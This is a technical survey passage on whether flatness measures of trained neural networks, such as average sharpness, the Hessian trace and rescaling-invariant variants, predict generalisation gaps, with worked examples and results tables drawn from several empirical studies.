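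Rotating the weights can change the adaptive trace even when the loss stays the same. Let $q$ and $k$ be vectors of two weights each, with loss $\tfrac12(q\cdot k-2)^2$. Both $q=k=(\sqrt2,0)$ and $q=k=(1,1)$ give zero loss, and rotating both vectors by 45 degrees turns the first pair into the second. The adaptive trace is $2\sum_iq_i^2k_i^2$, which is 8 for the first pair and 4 for the second. The ordinary trace is 4 for both because rotations don't affect it, but stretching $q$ and shrinking $k$ by the same factor would change it.

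The value and output matrices of attention can be changed together without changing the function, just as the query and key matrices can. For a layer with four square matrices of size $d\times d$, da Silva and colleagues count $4d^2$ weights and $2d^2$ independent ways to make such changes, so half of the dimensions are redundant.

Adding 100 to the bias of every class score leaves all predicted probabilities the same. Average sharpness with fixed noise also stays the same, but adaptive noise makes it depend on the shift. At $\sigma=0.01$, each score now receives adaptive noise of size about 1, which can easily change the loss. Opazo's objection to Han and colleagues' flatness proxy used the same kind of shift.

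### Confident networks and the scale of the outputs

Multiplying all the class scores by a positive number changes the predicted probabilities but not the predicted classes. If the network already classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the scores drives the cross-entropy loss towards zero. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that adaptive sharpness also falls towards zero, even for a linear model. A network can therefore look flatter just because its predictions are more confident.

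For average sharpness, this depends on the noise scale. Take one example with two classes, where the margin between the two scores is equal to a single weight $m$. The adaptive trace is $m^2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the right class:

| Margin $m$ | Adaptive trace | Adaptive average sharpness, $\sigma=0.1$ | Adaptive average sharpness, $\sigma=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.283 | 0.0015 | 0.068 |
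| 10 | 0.005 | 0.00003 | 0.062 |
| 100 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.43 |

With $\sigma=0.1$, average sharpness falls towards zero, as the trace does. With $\sigma=0.5$, the noise reverses the weight's sign about 2% of the time, and the network then gives the wrong answer. The loss on a wrong answer grows in proportion to the margin, so average sharpness eventually rises with confidence. This could be one reason average sharpness and the trace behave differently in Cheng and colleagues' tests with noise of this size.

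Andriushchenko and colleagues adopt a remedy that they credit to Tsuzuku and colleagues. For each example, they divide the $K$ class scores $f_1,\dots,f_K$ by their standard deviation:

$$\tilde f_k=\frac{f_k}{\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{j}(f_j-\bar f)^2}},$$

where $\bar f$ is the mean score. With ten classes and scores of 10 for the right class and 0 for the rest, the standard deviation is 3 and the normalised scores are 3.33 and 0. Scores of 100 and 0 give the same result. The right class gets a probability of 0.76 in both cases, so confidence can no longer push the loss to zero.

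Normalising the scores discards some information. With only two classes, the normalised scores always differ by exactly 2, however close the original scores were. The normalised loss then changes only when the predicted class does, so its Hessian is zero wherever it exists and the trace is useless. Average sharpness can still detect changes in the predicted class.

Whether to normalise also depends on whether the generalisation gap is defined by error rate or by loss. A measure of the gap in error rates should not depend on the scale of the scores. The gap in loss depends on the network's confidence, which changes with that scale, so a measure that is independent of scale would leave out a real difference between networks.

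### Other ways to remove the scale

The alternatives to adaptive noise cover different rescalings. One is to rescale each network to a standard version and measure that. Bisla and colleagues do this by balancing the network before adding fixed noise. Working from the first layer to the last, they divide each filter's weights by their length and compensate later in the network, so the function should not change. When they checked this on a ResNet18, the loss was 0.001463 before balancing and 0.001462 after.

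Tsuzuku and colleagues instead let the PAC-Bayes bound choose the noise. They give each layer $l$ its own noise scale $\sigma_l$ and look for the values that minimise

$$\sum_l\left(T_l\,\sigma_l^2+\frac{\|W_l\|^2}{2\lambda\sigma_l^2}\right),$$

where $T_l$ is the layer's part of the trace and $\lambda$ is a constant in the bound. At the best noise scales, the sum is proportional to $\sum_l\sqrt{\|W_l\|^2T_l}$, which they call matrix-normalised sharpness. Multiplying a layer by $\alpha$ multiplies $\|W_l\|^2$ by $\alpha^2$ and divides $T_l$ by $\alpha^2$, so the measure doesn't change.

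Ibayashi and colleagues define minimum sharpness as the lowest trace that any rescaling of whole layers can reach. The scaling factors must multiply to 1, so the product of the layers' traces is fixed, and their sum is lowest when they are all equal. For $D$ layers, the minimum is

$$D\,(T_1T_2\cdots T_D)^{1/D}.$$

This formula gives 20 both for layer traces of 10 and 10 and for 0.1 and 1,000.

Both of these measures assume that a whole layer changes scale together. But *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) sets out how each hidden unit can have its own factor, with its incoming weights multiplied and its outgoing weights divided. Take two units like the one in the earlier example, each with $a=b=1$, and apply a factor of 10 first to both units and then to only one:

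| Measure | Original | Both units rescaled | One unit rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 40 | 2,000 | 1,020 |
| Hessian trace after balancing | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Adaptive Hessian trace | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Matrix-normalised sharpness | 12.6 | 12.6 | 63.9 |
| Minimum sharpness | 40 | 40 | 202 |

Tsuzuku and colleagues noticed this weakness in their first measure. Their final version, normalised sharpness, gives each row and column of a weight matrix its own factor, and the variance of the noise on a weight is the product of its row and column factors. As a result, the rescaling in the last column leaves normalised sharpness unchanged. According to da Silva and colleagues, relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues proposed in 2021, also stays the same when layers or single units are rescaled.

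*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* defines sharpness as $\operatorname{tr}(G^{-1}H)$, which is intended to be the same for every smooth choice of variables. Here $G$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how fast the predicted probabilities change as the weights move. At a minimum, a change of variables affects $G$ and $H$ in the same way. For example, if a single weight $w$ has its minimum at $w=1$, writing it as $v^3$ multiplies both $G$ and $H$ by 9, so their ratio stays the same.

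The proof requires $G$ to be invertible, but in a ReLU network it is not. Moving the weights along a rescaling doesn't change the predictions, so $G$ has a zero eigenvalue in that direction. The experiments avoid this problem by using only the diagonal of $G$ and adding a small constant to it, and the paper notes that the diagonal version is only approximately invariant.

In a plain ReLU network trained on cross-entropy, $G$ and $H$ have the same diagonal when both are computed from the same data, because $G$ is then the Gauss-Newton matrix. Without the added constant, every ratio $H_{ii}/G_{ii}$ would be 1, and the measure would equal the number of weights with nonzero curvature. For networks like the paper's MNIST model, most of the variation in the measure must therefore come from the added constant or from sampling error.

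### Is invariance enough?

If rescaling the weights changes a measure but not the function the network computes, the measure partly reflects something irrelevant to generalisation. Invariance to rescaling removes this source of error, but it gives no reason to expect the measure to track the generalisation gap. For example, the number of weights is unchanged by every rescaling, but it can't distinguish two networks of the same size.

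Some experiments suggest that removing this error helps. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels. The generalisation gap had a correlation of 0.708 with the Hessian trace and 0.911 with normalised sharpness. Ibayashi and colleagues found a similar relation for minimum sharpness on handwritten digits with shuffled labels. However, these tests are easy because random labels force a network to memorise, which widens the gap and is likely to affect the weights in many other ways.

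*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why an invariant trace could matter. The theory treats all weights related by a symmetry as a single point and takes the trace over the space of these points. The first layer multiplies its weights by the input, so a small change in the input has the same effect as some small change in those weights. If a network fits its data perfectly under squared loss and the size of its first layer is limited, a low trace therefore limits how fast the output changes around the training inputs. This also limits the network's errors on new inputs that are close enough to the training inputs.

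Miyagawa's trace depends on how we measure distance between these points, and the symmetries alone don't settle that choice. Different choices can reverse a ranking. Andriushchenko and colleagues show how this can happen in a diagonal linear network, which multiplies input $i$ by $\beta_i=u_iv_i$, where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are its weights. For uncorrelated inputs of equal size, the adaptive trace of a network that fits its data is proportional to $\sum_i\beta_i^2$. If the noise variance is instead proportional to $|u_i|/|v_i|$ on $u_i$ and to $|v_i|/|u_i|$ on $v_i$, the result is proportional to $\sum_i|\beta_i|$. (The paper's printed formula has these two factors the wrong way round.) Neither result changes when we rescale $u_i$ and $v_i$, yet they can disagree:

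| Coefficients $\beta$ | $\sum_i\beta_i^2$ | $\sum_i\lvert\beta_i\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(2,\,0,\,0,\,0)$ | 4.00 | 2.0 |
| $(0.9,\,0.9,\,0.9,\,0.9)$ | 3.24 | 3.6 |

The two measures rank the networks in opposite orders, with the second network flatter under the first measure. Which ranking predicts test performance depends on the data. If only a few inputs affect the true answer, a low $\sum_i|\beta_i|$ suggests good test performance. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such networks on a problem where 90% of the true coefficients were zero, and the rescaled trace that approximates this sum had a τ of about 0.8 with the test loss. On a similar problem, da Silva and colleagues found the opposite relationship, a τ of −0.68, for worst-case adaptive sharpness, which is also invariant to rescaling but depends on the largest coefficient.

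da Silva and colleagues then tried to account for attention's symmetries as well. Their geodesic sharpness is a worst-case measure that follows curved paths through weight space, chosen so that equivalent networks get the same value. Adaptive sharpness is its first-order approximation. On the diagonal networks, it strengthened the correlation to −0.83 or −0.86, depending on how they measured distance. It also gave stronger correlations than adaptive sharpness for fine-tuned transformers, but with different signs, at about −0.7 for image classifiers and 0.28 to 0.38 for language classifiers. The sharper image classifiers had the smaller generalisation gaps, so even after removing the symmetries, one would need to know the task before using the measure to choose between networks.

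## How well has average sharpness predicted generalisation gaps?

In the largest test so far, on small image classifiers, average sharpness correctly ordered about two thirds of pairs of networks by generalisation gap. This was clearly better than chance, but simple rules of thumb about training settings did better. In a stricter test, every measure, including two versions of average sharpness, was wrong every time under at least one change of settings.

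### True and random labels

In 2017, Neyshabur and colleagues made average sharpness a standard candidate for measuring generalisation. They wanted a measure that would be higher for networks trained on random labels, fall as networks got wider and generalised better, and distinguish between networks with zero training error but different test errors.

The reason for pairing average sharpness with the size of the weights is easiest to see in a ReLU network without bias weights. Multiplying every weight by $c>1$ multiplies all the class scores by the same number, so the predicted classes stay the same. But noise of a fixed $\sigma$ is now smaller relative to the weights and causes fewer errors, so the network looks flatter. Raising the noise to $c\sigma$ restores the original error rate. It also leaves the divergence in the PAC-Bayes bound, $\|w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$, unchanged, because the numerator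 and denominator both grow by a factor of $c^2$. A plot of average sharpness against the divergence, over a range of noise scales, is therefore the same for the original and rescaled networks.

Neyshabur and colleagues plotted such curves for networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, using noise that was partly adaptive. Networks trained on true labels had the lower curves, as described earlier. As the training set grew, the curves moved much more for random labels than for true ones. This was expected, because a network has to memorise each additional random label, while additional true labels mostly repeat a pattern it has already learned.

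In another experiment, every network was trained on the same 10,000 correctly labelled images, plus a varying number of images with random labels. All the networks fitted the 10,000 images perfectly, but their test error rose with the number of random labels. Worst-case sharpness alone tracked this increase poorly. But at a given average sharpness, the networks with higher test error had larger divergences.

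For the digit-recognition networks mentioned earlier, the curves stopped falling at 128 hidden units, although wider networks had lower test error.

These results support using average sharpness and the norm together, but they provide little evidence about average sharpness alone. The group compared a few curves by eye. Random labels are also an easy test, for the reasons given earlier.

### Over 10,000 networks

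Jiang and colleagues studied a large grid of networks, all trained on true labels, instead of a handful of curves. They varied seven hyperparameters, namely batch size, learning rate, weight decay, depth, width, optimiser and dropout (the share of signals that training switches off at random), and chose three values for each. Training a small convolutional network at every combination gives $3^7=2{,}187$ networks on CIFAR-10. Five runs of this grid, and another on photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), brought the total above 10,000. They computed more than 40 measures for each network.

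Training stopped when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01. With a fixed number of training steps, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss itself would have predicted the gap. The experiments did not use data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, because many networks could not reach the loss threshold with it. Each batch normalisation layer was merged into the convolution before it, and then noise was added.

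The measure of average sharpness was $1/\sigma^2$ from the search described earlier, where $\sigma$ is the largest noise level at which the network made errors on at most 10% of the training examples. A network that tolerates $\sigma=0.05$ scores 400, and one that tolerates only 0.02 scores 2,500. Because the limit applies to the error rate rather than the loss, the link between $1/\sigma^2$ and the Hessian trace does not hold here even for small noise.

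### The granulated Kendall score

Jiang and colleagues use a corrected version of Kendall's τ that compares only networks that differ in one hyperparameter. They call it the granulated Kendall coefficient, or Ψ.

For the learning rate, for example, fixing the other six hyperparameters leaves a group of three networks, one for each learning rate, and there are $3^6=729$ such groups. Each group has three pairs of networks, so its τ is 1 if all the pairs are in the right order, $1/3$ if one is wrong, $-1/3$ if two are wrong and $-1$ if all three are. The learning rate's score is the average τ over the groups, and Ψ is the average of the scores for all seven hyperparameters.

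With a complete grid, Ψ uses 15,309 of about 2.4 million pairs of networks. It leaves out all pairs that differ in two or more hyperparameters, including most of those someone would face when choosing between two unrelated networks. It also weights each hyperparameter equally, even though width had much less effect on the gap than depth.

Jiang and colleagues also ranked the networks by their true generalisation gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, to show how hard the task is. This "oracle" had a Ψ of only 0.487, because many of the gaps were close together.

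| Measure | τ, CIFAR-10 | Ψ, CIFAR-10 | Ψ, SVHN | Ψ, CIFAR-10, training stopped at loss 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sharpness, fixed noise | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.309 | 0.227 |
| Average sharpness, adaptive noise | 0.365 | 0.315 | 0.336 | 0.153 |
| Average sharpness with length of weights | 0.293 | 0.360 | 0.319 | 0.243 |
| Average sharpness with distance from initial weights | 0.064 | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.034 |
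| Worst-case sharpness, fixed limit | 0.399 | 0.406 | 0.372 | 0.191 |
| Worst-case sharpness, limit proportional to each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.256 |
| Worst-case sharpness with length of weights | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.365 | 0.218 |

A Ψ of 0.346 means that average sharpness ordered about 67% of the pairs correctly. The best version of worst-case sharpness ordered about 76% correctly and scored higher than the oracle. But its lead depended on how long training lasted. When training stopped at a loss of 0.1, all the scores fell, and with fixed noise, average sharpness did slightly better than worst-case sharpness.

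These results give little support to Neyshabur and colleagues' argument for adding the norm. Combining average sharpness with the squared length of the weights raised Ψ only from 0.346 to 0.360. Using the distance from the initial weights instead, as in the bound derived earlier, removed most of the correlation. The distance alone had a Ψ of −0.341, so networks that had moved further tended to have smaller gaps.

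Adaptive noise did not clearly help average sharpness either, despite being invariant to rescaling. It did much better than fixed noise when depth changed, but much worse when weight decay changed. Jiang and colleagues report a Ψ of 0.28 in one table and −0.13 in another for the version that combines adaptive noise with the length of the weights, so its performance is unclear.

Random variation between training runs can't explain these differences. Over five runs, the standard deviation of Ψ was about 0.005 for each version of average sharpness. The choice of hyperparameters and their ranges is a much larger source of uncertainty.

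### What a change of learning rate can do alone

Jiang and colleagues included another baseline, which doesn't look at the trained network at all. It ranks networks by common rules of thumb: higher learning rates, smaller batches, more weight decay, more dropout, and deeper and wider networks should all give smaller gaps. For optimisers, the rule puts stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum ahead of two adaptive methods, Adam and RMSProp. Each rule applies only to its own hyperparameter:

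| Hyperparameter changed | Average sharpness, fixed noise | Average sharpness, adaptive noise | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.744 | 0.505 | 0.733 |
| Weight decay | 0.609 | 0.147 | 0.735 |
| Batch size | 0.501 | 0.490 | 0.652 |
| Optimiser | 0.346 | 0.186 | −0.055 |
| Depth | 0.200 | 0.896 | 0.909 |
| Width | 0.056 | 0.195 | 0.171 |
| Dropout | −0.033 | −0.215 | 0.969 |

The rules average 0.59, more than any sharpness measure. With fixed noise, average sharpness clearly beats them only for the choice of optimiser, and it doesn't detect the benefit of dropout. The comparison is a little unfair, since the rules were developed over years of watching test results, while nobody tuned average sharpness to predict the effect of the learning rate. Still, a high Ψ doesn't show that a measure contains any information about generalisation beyond what the training settings already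 give.

The learning rate could easily produce a correlation between sharpness and the generalisation gap even if flatness had no effect on generalisation. Near a minimum with curvature $h$ in some direction, a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum along that direction by $1-\eta h$. If $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots by more than the last and the network moves away. At a learning rate of 0.01, training can settle where the curvature is up to 200, but at 0.1 the limit is 20. Higher learning rates therefore tend to produce flatter networks. Smaller batches can have a similar effect, because their noisier steps tend to push the network out of narrow minima. If either change also shrinks the gap in some other way, for instance by making individual examples harder to memorise, sharpness and the gap will fall together.

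Suppose we train two networks at each of three learning rates, and each increase in the learning rate lowers both sharpness and the gap. At each learning rate, however, the sharper network has the smaller gap. Sharpness correctly predicts which network has the larger gap in the 12 pairs with different learning rates, but not in the three pairs with the same learning rate, so τ is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. If we had trained only one network at each learning rate, τ would be 1 and we would have missed the reversal.

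The granulated score doesn't solve this problem. It prevents the effect of depth from inflating the score for the learning rate, but the learning rate still varies within each group. A high score shows only that a measure responds to a hyperparameter in the same direction as the gap does. To show more, we would have to compare networks with the same settings, or find changes that move sharpness and the gap in different directions. Kaur and colleagues found such a change for the top eigenvalue when they raised the learning rate with large batches.

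Jiang and colleagues also tested for a direct relationship. For pairs of networks with up to two hyperparameters known, they measured the share of the remaining uncertainty about which network has the larger gap that is removed by knowing which is sharper. They took the lowest share over all choices of hyperparameters as the score. Average sharpness with fixed noise scored 0.034, compared with almost zero for random numbers and 0.164 for the oracle. So no two hyperparameters fully account for the correlation, but what remains is small. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) point out in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that this doesn't establish a direct link, because three or more hyperparameters could account for the correlation together.

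### Judging a measure by its failures

Dziugaite and colleagues mainly objected to judging measures by their average score, because they argue that a theory should be judged by its weakest part. Suppose one measure puts 10% of pairs in the wrong order whatever we change, while another is always right except when we go from four layers to five, where it is always wrong. Both could have the same average score, but the second has a specific flaw that a theory of generalisation ought to explain.

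They trained 10,000 networks, ten at each of 1,000 settings, varying the learning rate, depth, width, dataset and number of training examples. For two settings that differ in one hyperparameter, they compared each of the ten networks at one setting with each of the ten at the other. The sign-error is the share of these 100 pairs that a measure puts in the wrong order by generalisation gap, and random guessing would give 0.5 on average. The robust sign-error is the highest sign-error across all the pairs of settings tested.

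They also removed comparisons that a finite test set can't settle. They gave no weight to a pair whose gaps differed by less than about two percentage points on 10,000 test images, and dropped a change of setting altogether if too few useful pairs remained. For width, they kept only 328 of 4,000 comparisons between settings. Jiang and colleagues didn't filter comparisons this way, so some of the errors in their width scores may be noise.

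All 24 measures had a robust sign-error of 1. For each of them, including average sharpness with fixed and with adaptive noise, at least one change of setting made it wrong in every pair that counted. (The study did not include worst-case sharpness.)

This criterion gives a measure the worst possible score if it fails completely on even one of more than a thousand changes of setting, so it can't distinguish a measure that fails once from one that fails constantly. The breakdown by hyperparameter is more useful. When depth changed, most measures failed in most cases, but a few PAC-Bayes measures did better. Average sharpness with adaptive noise usually predicted the effect of going from three blocks of layers to four, but failed completely from four to five. Almost all of its failures with depth were on CIFAR-10. On that dataset, no measure did much better than chance on average when depth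 changed, whereas average sharpness with adaptive noise had scored 0.896 in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. The two studies used different depths, and most of the earlier networks had dropout, while the later ones did not.

Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Dziugaite and colleagues divided every measure by the square root of the number of training examples. Even an otherwise constant measure would therefore have predicted that more data gives a smaller gap.

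Average sharpness did better at predicting the size of the gap. For each measure, the group fitted one straight line across all settings to minimise the worst error. Many measures beat a constant prediction, and those based on average sharpness showed some robustness. Average sharpness therefore seems to carry some information about the gap, though it isn't reliable for choosing between two particular networks.

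### Newer tests

Researchers still judge new sharpness measures by rank correlation across hyperparameters, as *Rényi Sharpness* does for its own measure. Other recent studies have changed the test conditions.

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, 2026) tested three types of convolutional network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and on corrupted or altered versions of them. Many sharpness measures correlated positively with the generalisation gap in both cases. The results were weaker for individual hyperparameters. In one architecture, similar to Jiang and colleagues', many of the measures tested were close to chance or worse on corrupted images when the learning rate changed, but were more reliable when weight decay changed. In the earlier study, average sharpness with fixed noise had worked best for changes in the learning rate.

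They also used each measure to pick one network from each of 26 sets, aiming for the smallest gap on the altered images. The networks picked by two sharpness measures averaged 0.132 and 0.144 on a scale from 0 (the best network in the set) to 1 (the worst). Those picked by accuracy on held-out ordinary images averaged 0.178, and random picks averaged 0.394. The difference between the sharpness and held-out accuracy results is within the uncertainty, and a small gap does not guarantee high accuracy. The results cover a family that mixes average-case and worst-case measures, so they are only indirect evidence about average sharpness.

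A sharpness measure can rank networks trained on one dataset fairly well without reflecting how hard that dataset is to learn. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 on three datasets of increasing difficulty, which were handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10. They computed Jiang and colleagues' measure, which combines average sharpness with the length of the weights. It was nearly the same for all three datasets, although the test errors clearly differed. They also report that measures of this kind typically do not change in response to wrong labels, which conflicts with Neyshabur and colleagues' early success with random labels.

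In *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026), sharpness tracked the generalisation gap when the batch size changed, but not across different optimisers. The paper measured sharpness by the top Hessian eigenvalue rather than the average. For a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, raising the batch size from 32 to 8,192 increased the top eigenvalue from 94 to 613 and the gap in loss from 0.229 to 0.399. A wider ResNet showed the same pattern.

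## Which predicts better when both are measured on the same networks?

In two direct comparisons, average sharpness ranked networks by generalisation gap more accurately than the Hessian trace did. The difference was small in Bisla and colleagues' comparison, where both measures were fairly accurate, but large in Cheng and colleagues', because the trace did no better than chance in most of their tests.

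### 2,916 networks with the same training loss

Bisla and colleagues trained ResNet18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 while varying seven hyperparameters. Batch size, learning rate, weight decay, width and momentum (the share of each training step that carries over into the next) had three values each. Batch normalisation was either on or off, as were skip connections, which carry a signal past a block of layers. They trained each of the 972 combinations three times, giving 2,916 networks.

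They stopped training when the loss reached about 0.01, which corresponds to about 99% training accuracy, and discarded any network that never reached that loss. After balancing each network, they measured the trace and the average loss under Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.01$, averaged the results over the three runs, and computed Kendall's τ between each measure and the generalisation gap. They do not say whether this is the gap in loss or in error rate. They say they used only one dataset and one type of network because the study took about 9,000 GPU hours.

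Average sharpness had an overall τ of 0.606 and the trace 0.538, which correspond to about 80% and 77% of pairs ranked correctly. The top eigenvalue scored 0.415, and a version of worst-case sharpness that searches only along the gradient scored 0.383. Jiang and colleagues had instead found that worst-case sharpness predicted better than average sharpness.

The results for single hyperparameters are less even. The last column below shows how well the hyperparameter itself predicts the gap, if we assume that smaller batches and higher values of everything else give smaller gaps:

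| Hyperparameter changed | Average sharpness | Hessian trace | Hyperparameter alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 0.990 | 0.938 | 0.971 |
| Batch size | 0.996 | 0.981 | 0.988 |
| Learning rate | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.793 |
| Weight decay | 0.428 | 0.328 | 0.314 |
| Skip connections | 0.655 | 0.229 | 0.269 |
| Batch normalisation | −0.085 | −0.081 | 0.096 |
| Width | −0.762 | 0.158 | 0.680 |
| Mean of the seven | 0.441 | 0.460 | 0.587 |

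Averaging the seven scores, as Jiang and colleagues do, puts the trace slightly ahead, but only because of width. Without width, the means are 0.642 for average sharpness and 0.510 for the trace. The overall τ presumably covers all pairs of networks, including those that differ in several hyperparameters, so average sharpness's failure on width lowers its score less there. Which measure predicts better in this study therefore depends on how one combines the results.

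The near-perfect scores for momentum and batch size are less impressive than they look, because the hyperparameters alone predict about as well. Momentum, batch size and learning rate also have related effects on training, so high scores on all three may partly reflect the same result. With a momentum of 0.9, for instance, a steady gradient moves the weights ten times as far as with none. Flatness and small gaps could well have a common cause here, as they could when the learning rate varied in Jiang and colleagues' study.

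Skip connections are a better test. Judging by the last column, adding them reduced the gap in only about 63% of cases, so a rule that always prefers them would be right that often. Choosing the network with the lower average sharpness was right 83% of the time, so average sharpness must contain some information about when skip connections help. The trace was right 61% of the time, slightly less often than the rule. Average sharpness beat the hyperparameter alone for five of the seven hyperparameters, while the trace did so only for weight decay, and by a small margin.

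Neither measure worked for batch normalisation. Networks with it were almost always sharper by both measures, but their gaps were hardly different.

### Why width separates the two measures

Wider networks had smaller generalisation gaps but higher average sharpness. Bisla and colleagues suggest that a wide network can outperform a narrow one even at a sharper minimum. This may be true, but the way they add noise could produce the same result.

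Balancing gives each filter a length of about 1, but the noise is longer on filters with more weights. In the last block of a ResNet18 of width 64, a filter has $3\times3\times512=4{,}608$ weights, and noise with $\sigma=0.01$ has a length of 0.68. At width 32, the filter has half as many weights and the noise has a length of 0.48. The wider network could easily look sharper just because its noise is about 40% longer.

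The trace fell slightly as width increased (τ = −0.127), while average sharpness rose (τ = 0.874). If the noise were small enough for the second-order expansion, both would change with width in the same way. So either $\sigma=0.01$ is already too large for the expansion, or the trace estimates are wrong in a way that depends on width. The estimates could be wrong in this way because Bisla and colleagues used only 100 eigenvalues, which may have missed a larger share of the trace in wider networks. The comparison may understate how well the trace predicts generalisation, but it is hard to say by how much.

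Average sharpness predicted the effect of width better in another of their experiments, which used ResNet18 networks of widths up to 64, trained for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data) with 20% of the labels wrong. Under these conditions, the test error can rise and then fall again as the network gets wider, a pattern known as double descent. Most of the measures, including the trace, followed the test error, and average sharpness followed it most closely. This does not contradict the main study's result, because these networks covered a much greater range of widths and the measures were compared with the test error rather than the gap.

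They also trained networks with ten levels of label noise and twenty levels of noise in the images. Average sharpness ranked second of the ten measures at tracking the gap. Like other tests that use wrong labels, this one is weaker evidence than the results with clean data.

### The contradiction ratio in twelve settings

Cheng and colleagues score each measure by its contradiction ratio, the share of network pairs that the measure ranks in the opposite order to their gaps in loss. A random ranking scores about 50%, and an exactly reversed one scores 100%. Thirty networks form 435 pairs, so a ratio of 13.3% means that 58 pairs are in the wrong order.

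The study tested twelve combinations of network, dataset and optimiser. For each, it trained about 50 networks with different hyperparameters and kept those with a training loss of 0.01 or less, which left between 24 and 58 networks per combination. It measured average sharpness with adaptive noise at $\sigma=0.5$ and divided the result by $\sigma^2$. It treats the trace as the limit of this measure as the noise goes to zero, which would make that trace the adaptive Hessian trace.

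The study also includes measures of complexity, meaning how large or elaborate the learned network is. The simplest is the length of the weight vector. The function norm is the squared length of the network's outputs, listed together for a fixed set of inputs, so it depends on the function rather than on how the weights represent it. The table gives the contradiction ratio of each measure used alone:

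| Network | Optimiser | Trace | Average sharpness | Function norm | Length of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| ResNet18 | SGD | 55.4% | 13.3% | 25.7% | 14.0% |
| VGG13 | SGD | 63.3% | 21.2% | 24.1% | 18.2% |
| ResNet18, no normalisation | SGD | 63.4% | 19.1% | 16.2% | 36.4% |
| VGG13, no normalisation | SGD | 56.8% | 17.5% | 13.1% | 46.7% |
| ResNet18 | AdamW | 78.4% | 38.3% | 19.7% | 13.6% |
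| VGG13 | AdamW | 55.5% | 21.3% | 12.6% | 20.6% |
| ResNet18, no normalisation | AdamW | 78.3% | 14.8% | 13.8% | 17.6% |
| VGG13, no normalisation | AdamW | 61.7% | 20.1% | 24.6% | 15.9% |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | | |
| WideResNet | SGD | 46.0% | 5.8% | 10.9% | 11.2% |
| WideResNet, no normalisation | SGD | 58.1% | 46.3% | 29.1% | 41.9% |
| Vision transformer | AdamW | 84.8% | 26.6% | 12.0% | 13.0% |
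| Vision transformer, no normalisation | AdamW | 39.4% | 32.0% | 17.2% | 54.0% |

(AdamW is a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step.)

Average sharpness has the lower ratio in all twelve settings, with a mean of 23% against 62% for the trace. Most of these differences are far too large to be due to chance. If a measure were unrelated to the gap, its ratio for 30 networks would usually fall within about 6 percentage points of 50%. For ResNet18 with SGD, the trace's 55.4% is consistent with no relationship, while average sharpness's 13.3% clearly is not. Average sharpness does no better than chance in one setting, WideResNet without batch normalisation, where its ratio is 46.3% across 47 networks.

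For the vision transformer, the network with the higher trace had the smaller gap in 84.8% of pairs, which is too far above 50% to be chance. The trace is therefore related to the gap in this setting, but in the opposite direction to what the flat-minima conjecture predicts. The same is true of ResNet18 with AdamW, with or without batch normalisation.

Averaging over directions seems to help too. At the same large noise scale, a measure based on the worst direction had a higher contradiction ratio than average sharpness in ten of the twelve settings. For WideResNet with batch normalisation, the ratios were 12.3% and 5.8%.

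The trace is easy to beat here, though. Average sharpness is the best of the study's eight measures in only one setting, WideResNet with batch normalisation. The function norm has a lower ratio than average sharpness in eight of the twelve settings, and even the length of the weights does in six.

### More noise, better predictions

As $\sigma$ shrinks, average sharpness approaches a multiple of the trace, so at small enough $\sigma$ the two must rank networks in the same order. If the trace here is the adaptive one, the contradiction ratio for ResNet18 with SGD must therefore fall from about 55% at very small $\sigma$ to 13% at $\sigma=0.5$. Cheng and colleagues plotted results for several noise scales, each time combining sharpness with a measure of complexity. Larger noise often, but not always, gave fewer contradictions.

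Differences between two versions of their paper also suggest that details of the measurement matter. In the earlier version, a straight-line fit on average sharpness with adaptive noise explained 46% of the variation in the gap for ResNet18 with SGD, and 1% for the vision transformer. In the revised version, at $\sigma=0.5$, it explains 86% and 56%. The networks seem to be largely the same, so the change probably comes from how they measured sharpness, and the noise scale is an obvious candidate.

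Large noise might help because it reaches a region where training has not already pushed the loss close to zero. It might also help for a reason that counts against average sharpness. Noise this large may cause many wrong answers on the training data, and the loss on those grows with the network's confidence, so average sharpness would partly measure the size of the class scores. Large scores also raise the test loss on every mistake, which widens the gap between training and test loss.

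The function norm measures the size of the scores directly and predicts the gap well, which fits this second explanation. But average sharpness cannot be just a noisy version of the function norm. For ResNet18 with SGD, average sharpness makes about half as many mistakes as the function norm. A linear fit also explains 95% of the variation in the gap when it uses both measures, compared with 86% for average sharpness alone and 20% for the function norm alone.

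Measuring the gap in error rates would help to settle this, because error rates don't depend on the scale of the scores. A measure that works only by detecting large scores should be much worse at predicting the gap in error rates.

### Combining sharpness with complexity

The PAC-Bayes bound contains a sharpness term and a complexity term, so Cheng and colleagues mainly wanted to know how well the two together predict the generalisation gap. To avoid assuming a formula for combining them, they compared two networks only if one was lower on both measures. That network should have the smaller gap, and the Pareto contradiction rate is the share of comparisons in which it does not.

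With the function norm as the complexity measure, the results look excellent for both sharpness measures. For ResNet18 with SGD, the rate is 1.5% with average sharpness and 1.2% with the trace. It seems strange that the trace does so well here, since on its own it is no better than chance.

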